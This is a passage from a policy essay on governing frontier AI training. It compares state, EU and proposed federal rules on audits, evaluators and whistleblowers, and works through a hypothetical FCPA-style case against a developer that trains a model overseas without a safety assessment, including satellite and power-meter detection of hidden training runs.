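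Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the precursor ban is far too broad. One of the six traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research, which would mean the bill outlaws products already on the market. The objection is strong, and Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. The full bill remains in committee and has little chance in the current Congress.

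### Outside evaluators and auditors

California and New York require a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but do not require it to use any. From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this requirement as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two.

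The Illinois auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

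These rights are considerable on paper, but METR points out that the audit checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The developer also chooses its auditor each year, so it could switch to a less demanding one. The law gives the auditor no express right to visit a foreign data centre, although a developer that kept the relevant records there would have to produce them.

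The EU Code says developers should normally engage independent evaluators to study each new frontier model, and to study their most capable models again at least every six months. The evaluators should have enough computing power and information, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before its release. They may also need versions of the model with few safeguards and records of its internal workings. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to or safer than one already assessed.

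Other evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. Sayidali and colleagues note that developers can cut off invited testers by enforcing their terms of service or suspending their accounts, and that independent researchers who test a model uninvited may face a lawsuit. A company has good reason to want the power to remove someone who abuses access to an unreleased model, but it can also use that power against an evaluator who finds something embarrassing. Evaluators who expect this may be slower to publish.

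### Protection for whistleblowers

Staff are likely to know about a dangerous training run long before any regulator does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

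An employee who sues has to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

METR reads these protections as covering employees based in California. It says a separate state rule protects other California staff who report violations, and that Illinois has similar protections, which may even cover reports to the press. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law, unusually, also protects private-sector employees who report dangers that are not illegal. People whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable rights against retaliation. An engineer working for an American developer in Abu Dhabi on a local contract would probably have none of these protections.

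Congress has not filled the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the danger broke no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress tries to pass every year.

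Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support Grassley's bill but identify several weaknesses. The bill covers only violations of federal law, although the binding rules on frontier developers are in state law. An employee who reported that a company had broken its published framework would therefore also have to show a substantial danger. When an employee reports a danger, the bill also requires that the company "failed to appropriately respond", so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. And the bill would not protect the staff of an outside evaluation group that tests a model under an unpaid partnership with the developer.

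The analysis does not discuss employees abroad. Congress had to amend an earlier whistleblower law in 2010 to cover the subsidiaries of listed companies, after the Labor Department dismissed many complaints from subsidiary employees. If the AI bill likewise does not mention overseas staff, judges are likely to apply the Siemens ruling to it.

None of these measures gives people who report violations a share of the penalties. In Illinois the money goes to a fund that the attorney general controls. Speaking out can be a large financial risk for AI staff, who receive much of their pay in shares. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. If California paid informants up to 30% of the penalty, as the SEC does, an informant could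 earn at most $300,000 from a single violation.

Employees of a listed developer, including those abroad, could still qualify for an SEC reward, but only if the company had misled investors about its safety work. An unsafe training run would not be enough on its own.

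## An overseas training run under FCPA-style enforcement

Campaigners have already proposed copying the FCPA for other purposes. ICAR's policy brief *Building the U.S. Model for Corporate Accountability* (2024) outlines an "FCPA for Human Rights". A company would break this law if it knew or should have known about abuses anywhere in its supply chain. It would also have to check its suppliers, keep records of the checks and report to the SEC. Victims could sue, which they cannot do under the FCPA. ICAR says Congress would have to state expressly that the right to sue applies abroad, because judges have read older human rights statutes narrowly.

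Under Extinction Bounties' scheme, anyone who reports a forbidden AI project would collect the developer's fine. Its paper *Making It Global* favours a treaty but cites the FCPA as evidence that the United States could act alone against anyone who operates within its borders or does business with its citizens. The FCPA is narrower, because selling to Americans does not by itself bring a foreign company under it.

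### A run without an assessment

Suppose Congress barred anyone from starting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations until the developer had completed a safety assessment and filed it with a federal regulator. Suppose the law also copied the FCPA's penalties, its accounting rules and its list of who is bound. This would go well beyond the state laws now in force, none of which requires a test before training.

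A developer incorporated in Delaware and run from California has shares listed in New York. Its wholly owned subsidiary in a Gulf state rents 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a local company's data centre. A rival is about to release a stronger model, so the head of research in California approves a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations with no assessment. An American research director posted abroad by the parent leads the work. A British engineer employed by the subsidiary manages the run day to day, and local technicians look after the building. The company records the cost in its books as "infrastructure testing".

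An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips average a third of that speed, the run takes about 104 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW). Stargate UAE, the planned cluster in Abu Dhabi, will have 1,000 MW of capacity and cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At the same cost per megawatt, the site in the example would cost about $3.9 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, the run accounts for about $220 million of that cost.

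### What each tool would catch

Nationality jurisdiction would reach the parent and the American director. The U.S. Code forbids American companies and nationals to do "any act outside the United States in furtherance of" a bribe, and a similar clause could cover any act in furtherance of an unassessed run. Read literally, that would include a technician who replaces a cable. The technician probably assumes that the company did the assessment, so the FCPA's definition of knowledge would exclude him. Because that definition covers deliberate ignorance, a director who avoided asking would still be guilty.

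The British engineer is harder to charge. Under the Second Circuit's ruling in *Hoskins*, prosecutors in that circuit could not charge him as a conspirator and would have to prove that he was the parent's agent. Their case would be stronger than the one against Hoskins, because the American company in that case ranked below him and could not fire him. Here the American company is the parent, and it can reassign the engineer or cut his pay through its subsidiary. He would also use interstate commerce every time he sent results to California.

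If an American company ran the data centre, the law could bind the operator as well. The operator could then refuse to allocate chips until the customer proved it had filed an assessment. The government loses this option in the example because the operator is local. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48% of them by investment value, and 56% of those with AI uses. The American share today is uncertain because the dataset ends in 2024, before Stargate UAE, and more than a third of the investment had no identified operator.

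The parent would violate the accounting rules by recording a $220 million training run as infrastructure testing. Investigators could compare the chip invoices with the engineers' logs. An honest entry would have satisfied the accounting rules, however, even though nobody had assessed the model. A new rule could require a log of every large run, with the approver's name and the assessment's filing number. An empty field would then be strong evidence of the offence.

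Self-disclosure would work badly with the FCPA's penalties because the fine could be too small to give a company much reason to confess. Suppose a company saved $5 million by skipping the assessment. A court can impose a fine of up to twice the gain, so if prosecutors could prove only that saving, the maximum would be $10 million, less than 5% of the cost of the run. They could argue that reaching the market earlier was worth far more, but they would have to prove how much.

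That calculation would change if the developer could not use or sell the model until an outside evaluator had assessed it. For a model expected to earn $2 billion a year, a three-month delay would cost $500 million. A developer that confessed in the second week could pause the run, have the model assessed and avoid most of that loss. The deadline for confessing would have to be much shorter than the DOJ's, which gives a company 120 days to report after an internal complaint. With 120 days, this run would finish before the deadline even if an engineer complained on the first day.

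Paid informants are promising because many people have to know about a run of this size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews, as a highly feasible check on secret AI work within a year. But the existing reward schemes would need changes. For a tip about the false accounts, the SEC would pay 10% to 30% of the fine, or $1 million to $3 million, which may be less than a senior researcher's shares are worth. The DOJ's pilot excludes anyone who meaningfully took part in the crime, and almost everyone who understands a training run has taken part in it. The SEC instead reduces awards to participants, which would suit AI better.

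Extinction Bounties would give the informant the whole $10 million. That would attract more tips, but it would also reward an engineer for keeping quiet until the offence was complete. If he learned in January that a run planned for March had no assessment, he would earn nothing by preventing it and $10 million by waiting. A large fixed payment for any tip that stops an illegal run before it starts would remove this incentive. Congress would also have to protect staff abroad from retaliation explicitly, since the British engineer would otherwise face the same obstacle as the Siemens compliance officer in China.

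A monitor would come too late for this run, because prosecutors impose one only as part of a settlement. On the schedule in Ericsson's settlement, a monitor could then take 120 days to begin the first review, and another run could start and finish in that time. But monitoring an AI developer would be easier than monitoring a company with 100,000 staff and agents in dozens of countries. A developer carries out few runs of this size, so the monitor could check the assessment for every one instead of a sample.

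American prosecutors would need less foreign help than in a bribery case, since the approval, the budget and probably the code are in California. They would still need the host government to seize the data centre's logs, question the local technicians and arrest the British engineer if he stayed in the country.

### Changing the facts

If the parent is not listed, it would still be a domestic concern bound by the ban on unassessed runs, but the accounting rules and the SEC's civil enforcement would not apply to it, and informants could not collect the SEC's rewards. Prosecutors would have to prove the illegal run itself, because they could not bring the easier charge of false books. ICAR's plan would have the same gap, since its compliance duty covers only companies that must already keep accounting controls under the FCPA. An AI law could avoid the problem by requiring any company that trains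 above the threshold to keep records.

If the company has no American staff abroad, prosecutors could no longer charge the research director, but they could still charge the parent if someone in California approved the run. The parent's best defence would be that the subsidiary acted alone. Headquarters could plausibly be unaware of a $500,000 consulting fee, but hardly of a subsidiary spending $220 million on scarce chips to train a model with the parent's code.

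The statute would still not cover the foreign staff unless they were the parent's agents. Congress could change that by naming controlled subsidiaries and their employees in it. Congress declined to cover foreign subsidiaries in 1977, partly for fear of diplomatic trouble, and a host government might well object again. The United States could negotiate coverage in advance with the few countries that host such sites, which was impossible for bribery because American companies operated almost everywhere.

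FCPA-style enforcement would have little reach over a developer with no American parent. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a national AI law binds foreign providers only when they sell or operate in its territory. The United States could still apply its law to any American who worked for such a developer. A bipartisan bill in 2024 would have let officials stop Americans from working with foreigners on risky AI systems, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US lawmakers unveil bill for easier AI model export controls* (2024).

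Enforcement would be hardest where the host government wants the project. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, the company behind Stargate UAE's data centres. Gulf funds have also reportedly discussed joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI, which could give state investors a stake in the American developer, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. A government that owned shares in both the developer and the data centre would have two reasons to refuse to help American prosecutors.

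Congress would seriously weaken an AI law by copying the FCPA's defence for payments that the host country's written law allows. That defence almost never helps a company that paid a bribe, but a government competing for data centres could openly pass a law that allows training without an assessment, which would give every developer there a defence.

The same eagerness gives the United States bargaining power. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. A government that accepted those terms might also accept inspectors.

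### Where the precedent fits AI better than bribery

A regulator of AI training would have far fewer companies to watch than FCPA enforcers do. Karpoff and colleagues found 1,567 listed companies that matched the profile of those caught paying bribes. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks 99 of the largest AI data centres, most of them in the United States. The five that draw the most power belong to SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. A regulator could assign a team to each major developer. The DOJ and SEC could not do that for every company that might pay a bribe. This advantage will shrink if, as analysts expect, more than 200 models pass the threshold by 2030.

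The sites are also expensive and hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecasts that one Microsoft project will cost more than $100 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. The main clue in these images is the cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a test in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one.

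A developer could try to stay below that size, but the run would take much longer. These times use the same chip speed as the example:

| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Visible to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | 5 weeks | Yes, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | 11 months | Usually |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 9½ years | Seldom |

A company racing its rivals cannot wait 11 months, let alone nine years. It could split the work among many small sites, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at this. Large sites may also become harder to spot for other reasons. After Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf, the UAE is considering spreading its planned 5,000 MW campus across the country and putting some of it underground or inside mountains, according to sources cited by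 The Straits Times.

Deliberate concealment is a bigger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and that others could probably trace much of the rest. They estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of the size in the example. They therefore do not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think a site near the upper end would be hard to hide.

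A satellite image also cannot show whether a site is training a model or running a finished one for customers, but a power meter might. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did nothing to hide them, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs.

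In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If that held for the run in the example, it would take 200 to 380 days instead of 104. But all of the power data came from a simulation, and other computing work with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. Kimpson and colleagues have a good case for trying the meter at a real site, but a weaker one for treating its readings as proof in court.

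Investigators would find much of the evidence in the United States. The decisive act in the example is an approval in California, where American investigators can use subpoenas, whereas the decisive act in a bribery case often takes place in a foreign ministry, witnessed by an official who is also a criminal. A developer also has to release a model to earn much from it, and the regulator could then check whether the model had been assessed. Bribery cases offer no such check, because nobody publishes what a bribe has bought. A developer that used the model only internally could avoid the check, so the law would also need the log of training runs.

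Developers' dependence on the United States gives its government further influence over them. The FCPA reaches most of the world's large multinationals because they list shares in New York, as *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* explains. AI developers depend on American capital less than this suggests, because they can also raise money in the Gulf, but they depend heavily on American chips. Every AI project in the dataset of Richardson and colleagues that named its chips used American designs, and American companies had some role in 93% of AI projects by value. The US government can refuse to license exports of those chips, which is a faster and more certain penalty than a trial. That penalty will weaken if other countries learn to make comparable chips.

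### Where it fits worse

Bribing an official is a crime almost everywhere, but training a model without a safety assessment is not. Without a treaty to satisfy the dual criminality requirement, a host government could lawfully refuse to extradite the British engineer, and in some cases refuse to collect evidence. Panama had a reason to hand over Jald Jensen because its own officials had taken the bribes, but a government hosting a training run would lack that reason.

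The best reply is to place the offence in the United States. If the law requires a named officer of the parent to file a signed certificate before a run begins, failing to file is an offence committed in California, wherever the chips are. Many more countries would punish filing a false certificate, which is lying to the government, than would punish an unassessed run. The law could also require the developer's lease to give American regulators access to the data centre's logs, so they would not need to make a formal request. The engineer would probably still escape, but even without him, prosecutors could convict the executives who made the decision.

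Delay is a more serious weakness. The average publicly disclosed FCPA investigation lasts about 39 months, long enough for eleven consecutive runs like the one in the example. Late punishment makes sense for bribery because the harm is mostly financial and the threat may deter the next company. But if an unassessed model could help someone build a weapon, a conviction three years later would be little use, because a thief could copy the model on the day training ended.

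The law would therefore have to apply before training begins. The FCPA offers a small precedent, since the Attorney General gives companies opinions on planned transactions within 30 days of a request. The documents a company submits are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which would matter to a developer worried about its trade secrets. The company may also withdraw its request before the Attorney General answers. A version for AI would have to be compulsory, and a developer that withdrew could not start the run. The process need not cause a long delay, because the developer could apply while its data centre was being built, which takes far longer than 30 days.

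Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include official approval before training. It is hard to decide what should happen if the regulator does not reply. If silence counts as approval, a president who dislikes the law can defeat it by leaving the office unstaffed, but if it counts as refusal, the same neglect could stop American developers from training at all. Letting the developer go to a judge after 30 days would limit both dangers, if the judge had an outside evaluator's opinion to rely on.

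Even with advance approval, enforcement would still depend on political will. The DOJ dropped charges in the Adani case partly because it considered the matter foreign, and it could say the same about a training run in the Gulf. ICAR would let victims sue when the government does not, but that would not easily work here because an unassessed run may have no victims until it is too late to prevent the harm. State attorneys general would be better placed to sue, since some already enforce their own states' AI laws.

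The standard is also technical. Jurors can understand a secret payment to a minister, but they would need experts to tell them whether an assessment had adequately tested for the right dangers. A defendant could argue, often correctly, that the science was unsettled. If the law instead let developers design their own assessments, as ICAR would for human rights checks, a careless company could comply by filing a superficial one.

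Congress could treat questions of fact separately from questions of judgement. An officer could face prison for failing to file an assessment, leaving out a danger on a published list or reporting false results. Outside evaluators could decide before the run whether the tests were good enough, with a refusal to approve as the only consequence. Certification alone would be weak, as Ericsson's breach of its settlement suggests.

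The developer and the host government would need to agree on evaluators' access before the site opened. That access could include the power meter, the training logs and the right to test unfinished versions of the model. The US government could make the agreement a condition of the chip licence, which a host government cannot easily reinterpret once the chips have arrived. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include on-site inspectors, but their study does not examine whether governments would accept them. A host government that also keeps military data in the building would have a legitimate reason to refuse some visits. Placing training and military computing in separate buildings would resolve most of that objection.

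Finally, a developer might move its headquarters. An American company would stop being a domestic concern if it reincorporated in the Gulf, moved its managers there and had no American listing. Its American staff would remain bound wherever they lived, which would make the move harder. The European Union addresses relocation by regulating systems based on where people use them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a recital of the EU's AI Act under which the Act should also cover providers outside Europe if they intend the system's output for use there, expressly to prevent circumvention.

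That approach applies only after training, when the model can produce output. To regulate training as well, the United States could ban American sales of any model whose developer had not obtained approval before training it. A company that had moved abroad would then have to choose between skipping the assessment and keeping its American customers. The ban would not affect a developer that sold only in other countries or used its model only internally.

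Some rival developers would still not be bound by any rule. Brewster found that American officials deliberately enforced the FCPA weakly until other countries had agreed to similar laws, and officials would face the same pressure over AI. The studies of bribery also found that it rose among companies outside the Anti-Bribery Convention where they competed closely with companies inside it, and AI developers compete very closely. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose certifying countries whose rules meet an international standard. Certified countries would refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries or import products made with those countries' AI. A host government that wanted the data centre would then have a reason to want the assessment too. The plan requires the main chip-making countries to act together. The United States needed twenty years to get its trading partners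 to sign the Anti-Bribery Convention. Until a similar agreement exists for AI, US export licences are the nearest substitute.
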